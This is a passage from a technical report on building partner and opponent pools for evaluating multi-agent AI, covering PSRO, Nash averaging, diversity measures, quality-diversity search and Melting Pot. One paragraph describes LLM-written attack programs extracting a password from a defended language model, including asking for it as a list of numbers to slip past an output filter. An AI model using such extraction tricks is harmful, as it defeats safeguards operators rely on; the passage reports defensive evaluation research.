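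If all three bid 30%, each earns 51.5 on average. If one bidder switches to 50%, that bidder earns 44.2, and switching to 70% earns 28.9. No bidder gains by switching alone, so this is a *Nash equilibrium*. In many games the players have to randomise to reach an equilibrium, so the equilibrium gives each policy a probability. An evaluator can use those probabilities to weight the policies in a pool.

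An equilibrium of the table is an equilibrium only among the policies in it. A bid of 20% might beat all three, and the table wouldn't show it.

### Adding best responses

*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) automated the search for missing policies with an algorithm called *policy-space response oracles* (PSRO), which works as follows.

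1. Start with one policy for each player, such as random play.
2. Simulate all combinations and fill in the table.
3. Solve the table, usually for a Nash equilibrium, to get a probability for each policy.
4. Freeze the existing policies and train a new one against opponents drawn with those probabilities.
5. Add the new policy and return to step 2, until it gains nothing over the equilibrium or the budget runs out.

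Rock-paper-scissors shows how the pool grows. A win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, so the game is *zero-sum*, meaning one player's gain is always the other's loss. The pool starts with a player who always plays rock.

| Pool | Equilibrium of the table | Best response | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Always rock | Paper | 1 |
| Rock, paper | Always paper | Scissors | 1 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | Any | 0 |

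The gain stays at 1 after paper joins, although the pool has improved. A player who mixed one third rock with two thirds paper would lose only 1/3 per round on average to the best opponent. The table's equilibrium is to always play paper instead, because paper beats rock and scissors isn't in the table yet. In *Policy Space Response Oracles*, a survey of the method, Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024) note that the gain can rise from one round of PSRO to the next. They describe an alternative, which is to judge a pool by its least exploitable mixture.

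With exact best responses, the procedure always reaches an equilibrium in a finite two-player game, though it may have to add every strategy first, as it does here. In large games the best responses come from reinforcement learning, so a gain of zero means only that training found nothing better.

PSRO pools can make good training partners. Lanctot and colleagues tested a faster, parallel version of PSRO in laser tag, where an agent scores by hitting the other with a light beam. Agents trained the ordinary way scored 34% less in cross-play than with their training partners on the smallest map, and 72% less on the largest. Agents trained with the PSRO variant scored 5.5% and 15% less. In two other games, one about gathering apples and the other about reaching destinations, even agents trained the ordinary way scored almost as well in cross-play, so a varied pool could not have helped much.

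### Weights that ignore copies

When all partners count equally, duplicates distort the score. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, propose *Nash averaging*, which takes the weights from an equilibrium of the payoff table. If $A_{ik}$ is the payoff of policy $i$ against policy $k$, and $p^*$ is the equilibrium, the score of $i$ is

$$n_i = \sum_k A_{ik}\, p^*_k$$

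A zero-sum table can have several equilibria, so the method uses the one with the highest entropy, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which spreads the weight as evenly as possible. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that the highest-entropy equilibrium is unique.

Suppose a second copy of rock joins the rock-paper-scissors pool. The two copies share rock's one third, and the highest-entropy equilibrium splits it evenly.

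| Partner | Payoff of always paper | Equal weights | Nash weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 1 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Rock (copy) | 1 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Paper | 0 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| **Score of always paper** | | **0.25** | **0** |

Under equal weights, the agent that always plays paper looks better than average only because the pool contains two rock agents and it beats both. Under Nash weights it scores 0, as it did before the second rock agent was added.

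The individual weights are less stable than the scores. If the second rock player beat the first by a tiny margin, all of rock's weight would move to the second, but the always-paper player would still score 0. So a weight of zero doesn't prove that a partner is unimportant.

These weights also can't separate agents in this game, because always playing rock, always playing scissors and playing at random all score 0 against them. Equal scores are correct as a measure of overall strength, but an evaluator can't use them to see how the agents' behaviour differs.

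### Nash averaging in the prisoner's dilemma

Balduzzi and colleagues also have a version for agents and tasks, in which one imaginary player weights the agents to raise the score and another weights the tasks to lower it. If the tasks are co-players, this works for cooperative games too, because only the two imaginary players need to be in conflict, not the agent and its partner.

The ten-round prisoner's dilemma from the start of the report is a convenient test because adding a second tit-for-tat partner reversed the ranking. Balduzzi and colleagues rescale the scores on each task so that the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1.

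| Focal agent | with always cooperate | with always defect | with tit for tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tit for tat | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The equilibrium puts half the weight on tit for tat and a quarter on each of the other partners, so both agents score 0.5. A second tit-for-tat partner would split that half with the original, and the agents would still tie. The method therefore fixes the problem of duplicates, but the rescaling makes the defector's one-point lead with the constant defector count as much as its 20-point lead with the constant cooperator.

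The weights also depend on which agents take the test. Suppose an unconditional cooperator joins the two focal agents. It earns 30 points with the cooperator, 0 with the defector and 30 with tit for tat. The lowest score with the defector is now 0 and the highest is still 10, so tit for tat's 9 points become 0.9 on the new scale. The weights shift to one half on always cooperate, one half on tit for tat and zero on always defect. Adding the unconditional cooperator has taken all the weight off the only partner that exploits it, so all three agents tie at 0.5.

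The method gives every agent with positive weight in the equilibrium the same top score, so ties are expected. When Balduzzi and colleagues applied it to 20 players on 54 Atari games, a human tied for first with the best programs. They acknowledge that the method is adversarial, depends on the data and takes control away from the user. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) adds that it may judge agents on just a few tasks even when there is plenty of data, and that users can't give important tasks more weight. That last objection is serious for an evaluator who knows that some partners are more common or more dangerous than others.

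A reasonable compromise is to use the analysis to find duplicates, then set the weights by hand.

### What the diversity bonuses measure

Ordinary PSRO adds the policy with the highest payoff against the current equilibrium, which may differ only slightly from a policy already in the pool. Several variants therefore encourage the new policy to be different, though they define difference in different ways.

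*Rectified Nash*, from *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019), trains policies only against opponents that they already beat or tie with, so that each builds on its own strengths. The quantity it increases is *effective diversity*,

$$d = \sum_{i,k} p^*_i\, p^*_k \max(A_{ik}, 0)$$

which measures how much the policies in the equilibrium beat one another. It is zero if one policy dominates.

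*Expected cardinality*, from *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* (2021), estimates how many different policies the pool contains. It treats each policy's row of payoffs as a list of features. If $M$ is the payoff table and $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ are the eigenvalues of $MM^\top$, it equals

$$\sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{1+\lambda_i}$$

*A Unified Algorithm Framework for Unsupervised Discovery of Skills* (2022) explains that this number is appealing because repeated items have little effect on it, whereas they would reduce a determinant to zero.

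*Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games* (2023) measures diversity by behaviour instead of payoffs. It rewards policies that act differently from every mixture of the policies already in the pool. This aims to reduce *population exploitability*, which is how much an opponent can gain against the pool's least exploitable mixture.

These are the values for rock-paper-scissors, counting one player's gain.

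| Pool | Effective diversity | Expected cardinality | Population exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rock, paper | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | 1/3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Two rocks, paper, scissors | 1/3 | 1.67 | 0 |

Effective diversity doesn't change when paper joins, because paper takes all the weight in the equilibrium. Expected cardinality rises when paper joins, but it also rises slightly when the second rock joins, which adds nothing. Population exploitability gives the most sensible answers here, though it is hard to calculate in a large game because it requires a best response to every mixture.

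For a test pool, payoff-based measures have the advantage of excluding differences that don't matter, like the cooks' routes in Sarkar and colleagues' example. Two cooks who work equally well with everyone have the same row of payoffs, so including both adds little to either of the first two measures. However, Bighashdel and colleagues report that a wider range of payoffs doesn't necessarily make the pool a better approximation of the full game's equilibrium, which is why policy-space diversity was developed.

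### Why PSRO can miss conventions

PSRO finds paper and scissors because each beats what is already in the pool, but in a purely cooperative game there may be nothing to beat. In Hu and colleagues' lever game, for example, two strangers have to pick the same lever, and nine of the ten levers are equally good.

If the pool starts with a random player, the best response is any of the nine better levers, say lever 3. The equilibrium of the new payoff table is for both players to pull lever 3. Lever 3 is also the best response to that equilibrium, so the gain is zero and PSRO stops. The pool then contains only a random player and one arbitrary convention, with no player that settles on any of the other nine levers.

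Lanctot and colleagues note that outside two-player zero-sum games, PSRO can specialise in one equilibrium. They recommend giving every policy in the table a minimum probability during training. This makes new policies more robust but doesn't solve the lever problem, because lever 3 is still the best response when the mixture includes a small share of random partners. To find other conventions, the developer has to run PSRO from different starting points or add a reward for incompatibility, as CoMeDi does.

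### Many equilibria, many rankings

Even with a fixed pool, cooperation tests often have several equilibria, each of which weights the pool's members differently. If the players in the ten-round prisoner's dilemma can choose only always cooperate, always defect or tit for tat, both defecting is an equilibrium, because a player who switched to tit for tat would get 9 instead of 10. Both playing tit for tat is another, because a player who switched to always defect would get 14 instead of 30. Mixtures of tit for tat and always cooperate are also equilibria, as long as always cooperate makes up no more than four ninths of the mixture.

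Weights from the all-defect equilibrium would therefore rank always defect above tit for tat, and weights from the tit-for-tat equilibrium would reverse the order.

Letting PSRO add policies to the table removes the choice, but the result is unhelpful. The best response to tit for tat is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, which earns 32. The best response to that player is to defect from round nine, and so on. After ten additions, the newest policy always defects and has all the weight in the equilibrium. This happens because both players know the match length, so the same sequence wouldn't occur if matches ended at random.

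The pool from this run is more useful than its equilibrium weights. It contains partners that start defecting in round ten, nine, eight and so on, which an evaluator could use to see how an agent reacts to a late betrayal. The equilibrium weights give zero weight to every partner except the constant defector. They would also give zero weight to an unconditional cooperator, which an evaluator needs to test whether an agent exploits cooperative partners.

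PSRO partners also needn't resemble the people or deployed agents that the focal agent will meet. The procedure builds each partner as a response to the earlier ones, without using any information about how those people or agents behave.

### Correlated equilibria and other answers

Another way to solve the table is to find a *correlated equilibrium*. An outside source draws a combination of policies and gives each player only its own part, and no player can gain by switching to a different policy. For example, both players could pull lever 3 if a public coin toss lands heads and lever 7 if it lands tails.

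*Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* (2021) uses correlated equilibria in a variant of PSRO called *joint PSRO*. Any mixture of correlated equilibria is itself a correlated equilibrium, which isn't true of Nash equilibria. The method can therefore pick out the single solution that spreads probability most evenly over the combinations of players' strategies. If one partner pulls lever 3 and another pulls lever 7, this solution weights them equally. The paper tests joint PSRO on competitive, cooperative and mixed games, including a negotiation game in which it found the best possible joint outcome.

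This settles which equilibrium to use, but not how to find missing partners. If only lever 3 is in the table, joint PSRO is no more likely to add lever 7 than the original PSRO is. Joint PSRO also fits zero-shot tests poorly, because in those tests no outside source tells the focal agent what its partner is about to do.

*α-Rank*, which Wellman and colleagues describe in their survey, weights policies without using equilibria. It models populations that each usually play a single policy. Occasionally a mutant with another policy appears, and it is more likely to take over if it does well. A policy's weight is its long-run share of the population. α-Rank gives a unique answer in games with any number of players, but the calculation becomes very large as players are added.

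Bighashdel and colleagues list the *Nash bargaining solution* as another option, which maximises the product of the players' returns. In the three-script prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives $30 \times 30 = 900$, while exploiting a cooperator gives $50 \times 0 = 0$. The resulting pool would contain cooperators and tit for tat but no constant defectors. The choice of solution therefore largely determines what kinds of partner the focal agent meets, and an evaluator has to justify it like any other choice of partners.

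Duplicates become a problem again outside zero-sum games. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) notes that earlier attempts to extend Nash averaging to games with more players and mixed interests don't guarantee that adding copies leaves the other ratings unchanged, and it proposes a rating method that does.

### How fast the table grows

With $K$ policies and $n$ players, the table has $K^n$ entries. If the players are interchangeable, the number of distinct combinations is

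$$\binom{n+K-1}{n}$$

If players can share a policy, 20 policies give 210 combinations for two players and 177,100 for six. Running 10,000 simulations of each six-player combination would take almost 1.8 billion simulations.

Wellman and colleagues describe two main ways to reduce the amount of simulation: simulating some combinations and estimating the rest with a statistical model, or letting each of a few players represent a group. In one study of financial markets, tables for four or six players represented up to 216 traders, with errors that were small compared with the normal variation in the results. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) and *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) also present methods meant to reduce simulation.

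Whoever builds the pool does most of the work. Once the partners and weights are fixed, testing a new focal agent in a two-player game takes only one set of matches with each partner.

### Language models that write the best response

Reinforcement learning is the other part of PSRO that takes a lot of computation, and it produces networks that nobody can read. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with a language model that writes each new policy as a program. The prompt contains the rules, the programming interface, and either the code or a description of each opponent in the current equilibrium. In one version, the model gets up to ten chances to revise a program that loses to these opponents. In another, an evolutionary search called AlphaEvolve repeatedly prompts the model to modify the best programs so far.

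Hennes and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro and tested the results in 1,000-round rock-paper-scissors matches against 43 programs, most of them from old competitions.

| How the policies were made | Average score | Loss to the worst opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Model revises, sees opponents' code | 159.8 | 37.7 |
| Evolutionary search | 50.5 | 25.2 |
| Model writes once, sees no opponents | 135.3 | 614.2 |
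| PSRO with reinforcement learning | −108.9 | 423.2 |

Without information about its opponents, the model wrote programs that did reasonably well on average but very badly against one of the 43. Evolutionary search produced programs with smaller losses but a much lower average. The average was lower because the equilibrium gives little weight to weak opponents, so the search learns little about exploiting them.

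An older learning algorithm, contextual regret minimisation, averaged 164.8 and lost at most 16.3, better than every row in the table on both measures, so the comparison with reinforcement learning is less impressive than it looks. Hennes and colleagues accept that the model has probably read about strategies for this game, but argue that it still had to respond to a new mixture of opponents in each round of PSRO. That is true of the training, but the 43 test programs come from well-known public competitions, so the test pool is not really held out.

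For an evaluator, readable code may matter more than the scores. A person can check a program for passwords and sabotage, which is very difficult with a neural network. Readable code can still be complicated, though. The best program combines 32 predictors of the opponent's next move, weights their votes by the fifth power of their recent success, and also tries to infer how the opponent is predicting its moves.

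Hennes and colleagues describe two earlier systems from 2025. *LLM-PSRO* also has a model write programs, but it picks the best of several attempts without giving the model feedback. *Game of Thoughts* has the model choose its moves directly instead of writing a program.

Hennes and colleagues tested their method only in zero-sum games, but they expect it to carry over to other games. New work on the algorithm itself, such as *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026), is also often limited to zero-sum games. The method should run in other games without much change, but if a language model is asked for the best response to a partner who pulls lever 3, the correct answer is a program that also pulls lever 3.

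## How does quality-diversity search find distinct test partners?

PSRO finds only one of the nine good levers in the lever game, but an evaluator who knows that the choice of lever matters can ask for the best partner for each lever. *Quality-diversity search* applies this idea to any game. The evaluator names the behaviours that should vary, and the program looks for a good policy for each combination.

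A policy's *behaviour descriptors* are numbers that summarise how it acts, such as how often it cooperates. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes the best-known quality-diversity algorithm, *MAP-Elites*. The user picks the descriptors and a measure of quality, then divides each descriptor's range into bands. This gives a grid of cells, called the *archive*, which the program then fills.

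1. Generate some random policies, measure each one's descriptors and quality, and put it in the matching cell. If several belong in one cell, keep the best.
2. Pick a policy from the archive at random and make a slightly altered copy.
3. Simulate the copy to measure its descriptors and quality.
4. Put the copy in its cell if the cell is empty or the copy is better than the current occupant.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the budget runs out.

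A policy competes only with others in its cell, so a weak policy survives if nothing better behaves the same way. Mouret and Clune cite evidence that searching all cells together finds better policies for each cell than searching each one separately, because an altered copy of one cell's policy may be the best yet for another.

Unlike quality-diversity search, a search for the single strongest opponent gains little from finding a second weakness once it has found one that wins nearly every game. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) cites a well-known case in which researchers trained opponents that beat KataGo, a leading Go program, in more than 97% of games. Amateurs beat these opponents easily, but KataGo blundered against them.

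### An archive for the prisoner's dilemma

Suppose the two descriptors are how often a partner cooperates and how often it defects in the round after its co-player defects. Both depend on the co-player, so every candidate plays a long match against a player that cooperates or defects at random with equal probability each round. Dividing each descriptor into five bands gives an archive of 25 cells.

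| Retaliation | Cooperation 0–20% | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | 80–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100% | Always defect, grim trigger | open | Tit for tat, suspicious and generous tit for tat | impossible | impossible |
| 60–80% | open | open | open | open | impossible |
| 40–60% | impossible | open | Random, alternator, win-stay lose-shift | Tit for two tats | impossible |
| 20–40% | impossible | open | open | open | open |
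| 0–20% | impossible | impossible | open | open | Always cooperate |

Half the rounds follow a cooperation by the coin-tosser and half follow a defection. If the partner cooperates with frequency $a$ after a cooperation and retaliates with frequency $r$ after a defection, its cooperation rate is

$$c = \frac{a + (1-r)}{2}$$

Since $a$ is between 0 and 1, $c$ must lie between $(1-r)/2$ and $1-r/2$. A partner that retaliates at least 80% of the time can therefore cooperate at most 60% of the time. Leaving aside values exactly on a boundary, this rules out eight cells, so a full archive has 17 partners. Most games have no known formula like this, so an empty cell may mean that no policy fits there or that the search failed to find one.

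The nine memory-one strategies listed earlier fill only four cells. Tit for two tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, fills a fifth. The other 12 don't require a search, because an evaluator can choose $a$ and $r$ to land in any of them. Mouret and Clune say that MAP-Elites is unnecessary when you can move directly through the grid like this. MAP-Elites is useful for, for example, a cook controlled by a neural network, where nobody knows which weights produce which behaviour.

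The crowded cells are more worrying than the open ones. Grim trigger shares a cell with always defect because the coin-tosser soon defects, after which grim trigger never cooperates again. MAP-Elites would keep only one of them, even though they are the two opponents in Axelrod's proof and require opposite replies. Using a different reference player doesn't fix this, because grim trigger would look the same as always cooperate against an unconditional cooperator.

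### Should quality mean competence or harm?

The measure of quality determines whether grim trigger or always defect survives. If quality is the return a partner earns with a copy of itself, grim trigger gets 3 points per round and always defect gets 1, so the archive keeps grim trigger. If quality is the harm done to a focal agent that always cooperates, the archive keeps always defect, because the focal agent earns 3 points per round with grim trigger and nothing with always defect.

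Scoring partners by competence is better for estimating how an agent does with capable partners, and it allows every focal agent to face the same archive. Scoring them by harm to the focal agent is better for finding failures, but the resulting archive is tailored to that agent, so comparing agents raises the same problems as with ROTATE's generated teammates.

Raw harm also favours partners with whom nobody could do well, so regret is a better measure. The unconditional cooperator has a regret of 1 point per round with the constant defector and zero with grim trigger. The safeguards against password players are still necessary. An evaluator with enough budget could keep two partners per cell, the most competent and the one that causes the most regret.

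### Partners for Hanabi

In *Generating and Adapting to Diverse Ad-Hoc Cooperation Agents in Hanabi*, Canaan, Gao and colleagues (2020) used MAP-Elites to vary the partners themselves. Each candidate is an ordered list of rules, such as playing a card that is more than 60% likely to fit, and follows the first rule that applies. The two descriptors are how much the agent knows, on average, about the colour and rank of the cards it plays, and how often it gives a hint when it could. Each descriptor has 20 bands, which makes 400 cells, and quality is the self-play score.

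*Diverse Agents for Ad-Hoc Cooperation in Hanabi* (2019), which this work extends, reports that agents from the same cell in separate runs had different rules and played differently, but worked well together. This suggests that the descriptors captured something relevant to coordination, and that one partner per cell may be enough. It doesn't show that partners in different cells require different replies. The paper also reports that agents with poor self-play scores did best with certain strong partners, so self-play can underrate a partner.

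Canaan and colleagues then built an agent that tries to identify its partner's cell during the game and switch to a strategy prepared for that cell. This could beat a general-purpose strategy when the agent had the right cell, but the agent usually couldn't identify it, apparently because the partner's behaviour changed with the agent's own. The descriptors in an archive therefore describe how a partner plays with its reference player, which here was a copy of itself. An evaluator who wants to know which behaviours a focal agent met has to measure them again in the test games.

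### Football positions and kitchens

Samvelyan and colleagues used the same algorithm to vary the environment. Their method, *MADRID*, searches for starting positions in football from which a trained team does worse than a weaker team would. They targeted TiZero, an 11-a-side team for Google Research Football that had trained for 45 days. Each candidate position consists of coordinates for the ball and the 20 outfield players.

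The archive has 160 cells for the position of the ball and a third axis with 51 reference teams, namely 48 earlier checkpoints of TiZero and three bots that come with the game. For each position $\theta$, the program estimates TiZero's regret as

$$V^\theta(\text{reference}, \text{TiZero}) - V^\theta(\text{TiZero}, \text{TiZero})$$

where $V^\theta$ is 1 if the first team scores, −1 if the second does, and 0 if neither scores within 128 steps. The estimate is an average over four repetitions.

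With random positions, the average regret was slightly below zero, as expected when the target is stronger than the reference teams. In about 90% of the positions the search found, a nominally weaker team did better than TiZero. TiZero passed to players who were clearly offside, shot into its own goal and let slow dribblers get past its defenders. A version of the search that kept an archive but drew every new position from scratch did worse, so altering earlier finds helped.

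The amount of regret is less certain than the failures. The simulator is partly random, and the archive keeps the highest of many estimates for each cell, so some positions may have got in through luck. Replaying the final positions many more times would correct for this. MADRID also reused the bots and old versions of TiZero instead of searching for new opponents, so it can't reveal a weakness that only an unfamiliar style of play would expose.

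The environment can affect teamwork even when the focal agent stays the same. *On the Importance of Environments in Human-Robot Coordination* (2021) describes a system that generates Overcooked kitchens to change how a human and a robot divide the work. In an online study, workloads and the fluency of teamwork varied a lot between kitchens, although the robot always ran the same algorithm. But varied environments aren't a substitute for varied partners. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* reports that, in a foraging game, the gap between self-play and cross-play was smaller when training varied the partners as well as the environment.

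### A robot arm and a simulated user

*A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Fontaine and Nikolaidis, 2020) varies both the environment and the simulated user. In the task, a person uses a joystick to steer a robot arm towards a bottle, while the robot tries to infer which bottle the person wants and helps. The search changes the positions of the bottles and the inputs of the simulated user, who follows a straight path except at five points, each of which can be shifted up to 5 cm to the side. Quality is the time the robot takes, capped at ten seconds, so the archive collects failures.

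Fontaine and Nikolaidis wanted to know how far a user could stray, or how close the bottles could be, before the robot failed. They weren't interested in the single worst case, which might be a user who always pushes the joystick the wrong way, because such cases are easy to find and unlikely to happen. They therefore used the distance between bottles as one descriptor and either the user's deviation from the straight path or an estimate of the user's rationality as the other. The table gives the share of cells filled after 10,000 scenarios. CMA-ES is a standard method that searches for a single optimum.

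| Search | Distance and rationality | Distance and deviation | Distance and deviation, three bottles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 22.3% | 48.4% | 41.9% |
| CMA-ES | 24.8% | 38.9% | 34.5% |
| MAP-Elites | 62.8% | 63.0% | 57.4% |

Random search does badly because evenly spread settings don't produce evenly spread behaviour. For example, most random bottle positions give a middling distance. The same problem arises with scripted partners. If an evaluator draws the two response probabilities in the prisoner's dilemma uniformly, only 8% of the partners will cooperate more than 80% of the time with the coin-tosser, although cooperation rates above 80% make up a fifth of the range.

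One failure occurred even though the simulated user was nearly perfect. When one bottle stood right behind the other, the arm stopped at the first and stayed there. Fontaine and Nikolaidis traced this to a term in the robot's cost function that made it overconfident about any bottle it came close to. Removing the term fixed the failures they examined, and they reproduced some of the generated scenarios on a real arm. The simulated user also contributed to the failure, because it pushed the joystick only weakly when the arm was near its target. A real user pushing as hard as possible could have freed the arm.

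### Opponents that evolve on both sides

In *Foundation Model Self-Play*, Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025) varied the opponents and left the descriptors to language models. In Car Tag, a fast pursuer that can't turn sharply chases a slower, more agile evader. GPT-4o wrote 250 programs for each side. An embedding model turned each program's code into 64 numbers, which the system used to find similar programs in the archive. A language model then judged whether the new program was really different from them. The system added the program to the archive if it was different, and otherwise used it to replace its nearest neighbour only if it performed better.

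The resulting policies ranged from simple rules to tree search and methods that predict the opponent's next position. This version had the highest combined score for quality and variety, but it had a built-in advantage because Dharna and colleagues measured variety with the same kind of code embeddings that had guided the search. The best policies of each method did not differ by a statistically significant amount. Even without feedback, GPT-4o wrote good pursuers, probably because pursuit algorithms are common in textbooks.

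The bigger problem for a test pool is that different code can produce the same behaviour. Dharna and colleagues show several contrasting chases, which is encouraging, but an evaluator would still need to check that new programs test the focal agent in new ways.

The second game, Gandalf, is more obviously useful for finding failures. Attack programs try to get a password out of a language model protected by one of seven defences. The quality-diversity search found attackers that beat the first six, and these were often specialists. One asks for the password as a list of numbers, which gets past a filter on the model's answers but not past one on the incoming request. None beat the seventh defence, which combines four of the others.

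In *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity*, Anne, Turati and colleagues (2026) also vary the opponents on both sides, in Pong, a cat-and-mouse chase similar to Car Tag, and a game with two pursuers and two evaders. They point out that a policy in a competitive game has no behaviour descriptor of its own, because what it does depends on its opponent. One of their methods therefore has every candidate play the same opponents, and describes each candidate by ranking those opponents from the one it scores best against to the one it scores worst against. Candidates with similar rankings pose similar challenges, so the program groups them and keeps the best in each group.

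For each set of cats in the cat-and-mouse game, Anne and colleagues found the mouse that the set handled worst. The best cat in the set scored 0.81 against that mouse if the program had chosen opponents by ranking, and 0.47 if it had used behaviour descriptors. A score above 0.5 means the cat caught the mouse. The gain in variety was less consistent. By their measure of coverage, ranking did better for both cats and mice (58% and 62%, against 48% and 47%), but worse for the left-hand player in Pong (40% against 54%), and random choice was slightly ahead for both sides of the third game. Ranking also requires a tournament between all the candidates and the previous opponents.

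The idea should also apply to cooperation tests. If the focal agents rank in a different order with one partner than with the others, that partner adds information that the rest of the pool doesn't, even if its behaviour looks ordinary. But the ranking depends on which focal agents are included.

In *DEI*, Donaghy and Rastogi (2026) varied the language models that write the policies, using four models to alter programs for Core War, a game in which programs fight inside a simulated computer. The combined archive filled 80.6% of its cells, compared with 63.0% for a single-node search with the same number of model calls. The comparison changes both the number of nodes and the mix of models, so it doesn't separate their effects. A paper in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies quality-diversity search to cooperation, but varies whole teams of two.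 In its kitchen example, the descriptors are the number of dishes the first agent cooks and the number of dirty plates cleaned. The teams then serve as training partners for a generalist agent.

### When nobody chose the right descriptor

An archive can be full and still lack an important partner, because coverage measures only the chosen descriptors. The search still found the bottle failure, though neither descriptor measured alignment, because bottle positions could vary within a cell and the search kept the slowest scenario. Selecting for competence might have discarded that scenario, just as it discards the constant defector in the prisoner's dilemma.

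Learning the descriptors from data avoids having to name them. *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation* (2021) describes AURORA, which derives descriptors from sensor data. In an air-hockey task, its learned descriptors reflected several features of the data. The paper concludes that learned descriptors may measure variety more generally than hand-coded ones if the sensor data contains more information than the hand-coded descriptors do. But not all variety in the data is useful. A system that learns from positions could put Sarkar and colleagues' two pairs of cooks in separate cells just because they walk different routes. Learned descriptors are also harder to explain than "cooperates rarely, retaliates often".

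People can say which differences matter. *Diversity from Human Feedback* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2023) learns a descriptor from human judgements and then uses it in MAP-Elites. On a standard suite of quality-diversity tasks, the results were more varied by human standards than those from descriptors learned from data alone. Judging takes people's time, and they may miss a difference that matters to the focal agent. For example, someone who watched only the last hundred rounds of grim trigger playing the coin-tosser could not tell it from a constant defector.

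Fontaine and Nikolaidis suggest a less demanding approach: start with a few descriptors, study the failures, add descriptors based on them and search again. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation with an unconditional cooperator would be a sensible third descriptor, since it separates grim trigger from always defect. But each new descriptor with five bands multiplies the number of cells by five, so a third brings the total to 125 and a fourth to 625.

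## How do Melting Pot and the Concordia contest build held-out populations?

Quality-diversity search creates partners automatically, but DeepMind did more of the work by hand for Melting Pot, a test suite it released in 2021. Its researchers decided which kinds of co-player they wanted, trained each one for its role, and kept all of them out of the training of the agents under test.

### Separating the place from the population

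Leibo and colleagues divide each test into two parts. The *substrate* is the physical side of the game, including the map, the objects and the rules for how they move. The *background population* is the set of pre-trained co-players. A *scenario* combines a substrate with a background population. Developers may train their agents in the substrate for as long as they like, but never with the background population, so only the co-players are new at test time.

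Most of the original substrates have around eight players, so the test usually involves a group of focal agents, the *focal population*. Its score is the average return of the focal agents:

$$\bar R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i \in F} \mathbb{E}[R_i]$$

Here $F$ is the set of $m$ seats that focal agents occupy, and $R_i$ is the return in seat $i$. Background agents' returns don't count.

If focal agents outnumber background agents, the scenario is in *resident* mode and tests whether the group keeps cooperating when a few strangers join. If background agents are the majority, it is in *visitor* mode and usually tests whether newcomers can adopt the habits of an established group. A policy can do well in one mode and badly in the other. In Clean Up, for example, players earn points by eating apples, which stop growing if a nearby river gets too dirty. Cleaning the river earns no points. An agent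 that eats and never cleans does well as a lone visitor among agents that clean, but a group made up mostly of such agents soon runs out of apples.

A third mode, *universalization*, has no background agents and fills every seat with copies of one policy. In a game about keeping chemical reactions going, one type of agent scored well with the group it had trained with but badly in this mode. Some agents had learned a narrow job and relied on others to do the rest.

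### How designers make a bot

Melting Pot's background agents, called *bots*, are trained with reinforcement learning. A designer starts with an idea of how a bot should behave, then rewards it for the events that make up that behaviour. The game records these events, such as one player eating an apple or zapping another player. ZSC-Eval also uses event rewards, but it selects from many candidates instead of starting with a desired behaviour.

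Some behaviours are hard to express as a single reward. For these, the designers use what *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) calls the *puppet* method. They train one network to pursue several goals. The network receives the current goal as an extra input, which changes at random intervals during training, and earns reward for pursuing that goal. After training, a short Python script sets the goal according to what happens in the game.

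In Clean Up, one of the bots made this way cleans the river only when other players are cleaning. It has learned to clean and to do something else, such as eat apples, and the script switches between the two. This makes it a conditional cooperator like tit for tat, but with learned behaviours in place of single moves. When a lone visitor joins a group of these bots, nobody cleans unless the visitor starts.

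The bots will have to play with agents that don't exist yet, so the designers train them alongside agents that are likely to resemble future focal agents. For example, in a version of rock-paper-scissors where players collect items before they confront each other, the designers trained bots that specialise in rock, paper or scissors with "free" bots that pursued the game's normal reward. The free bots typically don't appear in the tests.

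Finally, each candidate plays 10 to 30 episodes with a fixed set of other bots, usually a mix of familiar and unfamiliar ones. The designers reject it if it doesn't do what they rewarded it for. A bot that passes may still behave differently when a focal agent does something the bot has never seen.

Because the substrates and bots are separate, designers can add scenarios without building a new game each time. The 2021 release had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded this to over 50 substrates and over 250 scenarios. It also added support for games in which players have different roles, such as two players who prefer different outcomes but both want to coordinate.

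### Agents that had never met a defector

In the original experiments, Leibo and colleagues trained groups of agents with three reinforcement-learning methods, for a billion steps per game. They also used each method to train a *prosocial* version, in which the players shared their rewards. Agents in such a group have no reason to defect, so they can learn to cooperate without learning how to deal with a player who defects.

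In two games, Stag Hunt and Bach or Stravinsky, prosocial agents from two of the methods did about as well with their own group as the ordinary versions did. But with unfamiliar bots, their scores were closer to those of a random agent, because defectors could exploit them. These agents are now five years old, but this is another case where training scores didn't reveal a weakness with strangers.

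Sharing rewards wasn't a disadvantage in Clean Up, where only the prosocial agents did significantly better than random. An agent that earns points only for its own apples has little reason to clean the river.

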